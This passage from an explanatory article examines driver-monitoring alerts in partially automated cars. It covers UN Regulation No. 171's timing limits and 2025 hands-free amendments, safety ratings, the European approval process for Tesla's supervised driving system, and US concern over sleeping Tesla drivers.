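The study had no group without alerts, so it can't show how these drivers would have behaved without them. The Volvo drivers Reagan and colleagues studied also became more distracted over a month, which suggests growing familiarity explains part of the change. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around alerts, but a driver can be inattentive for a long time without triggering one.

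### The case against frequent alerts

The Tesla drivers got an alert about every three miles. Many were undeserved, since the drivers had at least one hand on the wheel when 52% of the silent alerts began, and in eight of the nine lockouts for which the analysts could see their hands. Some of these drivers were probably just resting a hand on the rim, but they had reason to feel nagged.

Carmakers often start with mild alerts because loud ones could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving or braking hard. The risk of startling drivers is a good reason to start gently, but it doesn't justify a long delay before the first alert. Annoyance matters more if it leads drivers to switch off something that protects them, but insurance claims and crash records have not shown that combined systems prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevents. Safety may therefore suffer little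 if an irritated driver turns the system off and goes back to steering.

More accurate sensors would remove some of the conflict, because a car that detects a hand on the wheel can alert inattentive drivers sooner without bothering attentive ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave drivers less time to do other things, and that a car could escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering alerts. Their study provides no evidence for either idea.

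### Changing the automation instead of warning the driver

A car could also respond to inattention by changing how much of the driving it does. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose that it continuously estimate two deficits, each between 0 and 1. The driver's deficit is the share of his or her resources that is unavailable for driving, for example because of drowsiness or distraction. The vehicle's deficit is the share of full automation that the car can't provide. For a road of constant complexity:

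cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + vehicle's deficit − 1

If the vehicle's deficit is 0.5 and the driver's is 0.3, the result is −0.2, so together they have capacity to spare. If distraction raises the driver's deficit to 0.7, the result is 0.2, and the two can no longer do the whole task. The car should act before then, for instance by stopping safely.

This is a framework for research, and nobody has tested it in a car. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that there are no reliable methods yet for estimating the deficits, and that more automation may make the driver less involved. The sum also treats the abilities of driver and car as interchangeable, but in a Level 2 car, better automatic steering can't make up for a driver who isn't looking for stopped vehicles.

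Giving the driver of such a car more to do may help. Tesla's lockout does this crudely by leaving only adaptive cruise control available. But a car can't safely stop steering while the driver is looking away, so it has to get the driver's attention first.

### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for approving cars with combined systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It took effect in September 2024. Countries that apply UNECE vehicle regulations recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No 171 doesn't cover every combined system, because carmakers can still get automatic steering approved under an older regulation, No. 79, even if it runs together with speed control.

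Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver is "motorically disengaged" after taking both hands off the wheel, and "visually disengaged" when looking away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The carmaker defines those areas but can't include the dashboard or the instrument panel.

The car must then give a series of alerts. The table shows the longest cumulative times the regulation allows at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The last row comes from amendments on hands-free driving published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025).

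| Driver's behaviour | First alert | Stronger alert | Order to take control | Car begins to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks away | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Lets go of the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | Not required | 25 s |
| Lets go, but watches the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not required | 30 s |
| Looks away in hands-free mode at 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | 11.5 s | 16.5 s |

These limits are much stricter than those in the cars from the early Tesla crashes. In the car that crashed at Mountain View, the first alert would have come after three minutes without detectable force on the wheel. Even so, if a driver looks away at 130 km/h, the car can travel 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it must begin to stop.

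A car that stops in a live traffic lane can be hit from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two such crashes on freeways in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Both Teslas had driver assistance on, and both drivers died. Tesla withheld its account of the crashes as confidential, so the public can't tell whether the cars stopped because the drivers had not responded to alerts. Under Regulation 171, a car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway before it stops, if that is possible and safe.

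Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again, the same duration that reset the timer in Ford's BlueCruise. The original text requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances away but lets them choose how. The 2025 amendments require the car to issue another alert immediately if a driver responds to one and then looks away again for at least one second within the next two seconds. If the San Antonio driver looked up six seconds before his crash, this rule would have triggered an alert about two seconds later, with about 440 feet left to brake or change lanes.

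According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The regulation tries to address this partly by specifying what carmakers must tell drivers.

### What the car must tell the driver

The car must show whether the system is active or on standby, and tell the driver about manoeuvres, failures and any system limit it has reached or detects ahead. The carmaker must also provide free information that a layperson can understand about what the system can't do, how its modes change and how to override it. Ford's manual did not mention that, above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, and an omission like that would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

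UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers read and understand this material. Under the 2025 amendments, a car that has locked an inattentive driver out of the assistance system must ask the driver to read it, no later than when the driver switches the car off.

Other provisions deal with problems caused by combining speed control and steering. When the driver switches the whole system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that continuously controls speed or steering, so the driver shouldn't be left with cruise control running. But turning the wheel only has to override the steering, not the speed control, so the exit-ramp problem with Tesla's "Double Click" setting could remain.

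Before the 2025 amendments, the car could not resume speed control after the driver braked until the driver restarted it. Now it may resume by itself if the braking reduced its speed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. This is convenient after a light touch on the pedal, but drivers can no longer assume that braking switches speed control off until they turn it back on.

The regulation also allows the system to start only if the car's other required safety systems, including emergency braking, are working. BlueCruise had no such condition.

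### Hands-free driving

The 2025 amendments allow cars to omit prompts to hold the wheel on highways, at speeds up to 130 km/h. They became binding on 26 September 2025 in all countries that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, a web page that tracks the drafting, lists comments and proposals from the trade bodies for carmakers and suppliers in 2024, and a proposal by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, on drivers who are inattentive repeatedly or for long periods.

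In exchange for free hands, the car has to watch the eyes more strictly at high speed. The first alert must come within five seconds at up to 60 km/h. Above that, the limit falls in a straight line:

seconds allowed = 5 − 1.5 × (speed in km/h − 60) ÷ 70

At 100 km/h this gives about 4.1 seconds, in which the car travels 115 metres. At 130 km/h it gives 3.5 seconds and 126 metres. The distance grows little between those speeds because the time limit is shorter at the higher one, but at 60 km/h the car covers only 83 metres before the alert.

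The car must also alert the driver if their gaze hasn't moved for a significant time. This could catch some people who stare ahead without taking much in, a pattern that Tivesten and colleagues linked to crashing on Volvo's test track. If the car detects a limit ahead that requires hands on the wheel, it must prompt the driver at least five seconds before reaching it.

The rules lock inattentive drivers out of the system for at least 30 minutes. The lockout must come after the car has begun to stop because the driver was unresponsive, after at most two orders to take control, or after at most three stronger alerts within half an hour. The original text required a lockout only after the car had begun such a stop more than once.

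Stricter eye monitoring can't fully make up for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, because a driver who is already holding it can correct a steering error sooner.

UN working groups began extending the rules to more uses before much was known about how the first ones worked. In January 2026, the working party on automated vehicles approved a draft that would let cars start manoeuvres by themselves away from highways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and sent it to a vote in June. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) record that Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that these systems were getting too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems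 in the last one, which explains why the rules changed so often but is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe.

A separate proposal would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, also at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These roads would have no intersections, rail crossings or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. This definition would exclude the kind of road where the Williston driver hit a crossing truck.

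### Safety ratings, China and the United States

Safety ratings can set stricter standards than the law, but carmakers don't have to meet them. The San Antonio driver exceeded the limit in Euro NCAP's protocol, which counts a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30-second period, even if no single glance is long.

IIHS gives its top grade for alerts only if the car uses two kinds of alert, such as a message and a sound, within 15 seconds of the driver looking away or letting go of the wheel. By 20 seconds, the car must add a third kind or begin to slow down. These times are longer than those in Regulation 171, but in the first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS graded 11 of 14 systems poor overall, two marginal and one acceptable. The overall grades also covered criteria such as shared steering and whether the system worked with emergency braking switched off.

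China was writing its own national standard for combined systems in January 2026, which is why its representative was following the UN rules closely.

The United States does not apply the UN regulation and has no federal standard for driver monitoring, although the NTSB has asked NHTSA to write one. Mueller and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that NHTSA's guidance on designing driver-assistance interfaces was almost a decade out of date. An American carmaker can therefore decide how soon to alert a driver, though NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect.

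### Europe's vote on Tesla's supervised system

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171. At Tesla's request it kept its safety review secret, Popa reports. Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark followed, and Belgium gave its approval in June with some tests still to come, according to Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*. By October, drivers could use the system in seven EU countries, as reported in Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*

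EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states in a technical committee. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that this committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval. The 2025 amendments to Regulation 171 allow hands-off driving only on highways. Drivers have to notice cyclists and pedestrians far more often in a city than on a highway, and may have less time to react to them.

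Supporters can point out that the driver remains responsible and the car monitors the driver. How well the car does this matters, but the secrecy of the Dutch review makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its software, but RDW could publish how often drivers looked away or failed to respond in tests without revealing how the software works.

Tesla has made some concessions. In October, when Germany's transport minister backed fast approval, Tesla offered to rename the system, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Regulation 171 discourages misleading names, and an IIHS survey on the name "Autopilot" suggests that such names affect what people think is safe.

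In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car can exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with an 80 km/h limit, this lowers the highest speed from 120 to 88 km/h. If the driver looked away for five seconds at the highest speed, the car would travel 122 metres instead of 167.

Prior (2026) reported that Italy's support in November brought the number of states in favour to 12 of 27, three short of the number needed. By then, the committee's meeting was again behind schedule. The states had not voted as of December 1 but might do so on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

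### Drivers filmed asleep

In the United States, the debate concerns cars already on the road. On September 10, 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports that Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos collected by NBC News that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026.

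Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA knew of such videos and whether it had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when the cabin camera can't see the driver clearly. Tesla has said that both systems require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, because nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed and some of the people may have been pretending. But even a driver who is pretending is a fair test of a monitoring system, which should react to closed eyes either way. Under Regulation 171, a car that detected that the driver was no longer watching the road would have to begin stopping within 18 seconds if the driver ignored its alerts. No federal standard sets such a limit for cars in the United States.
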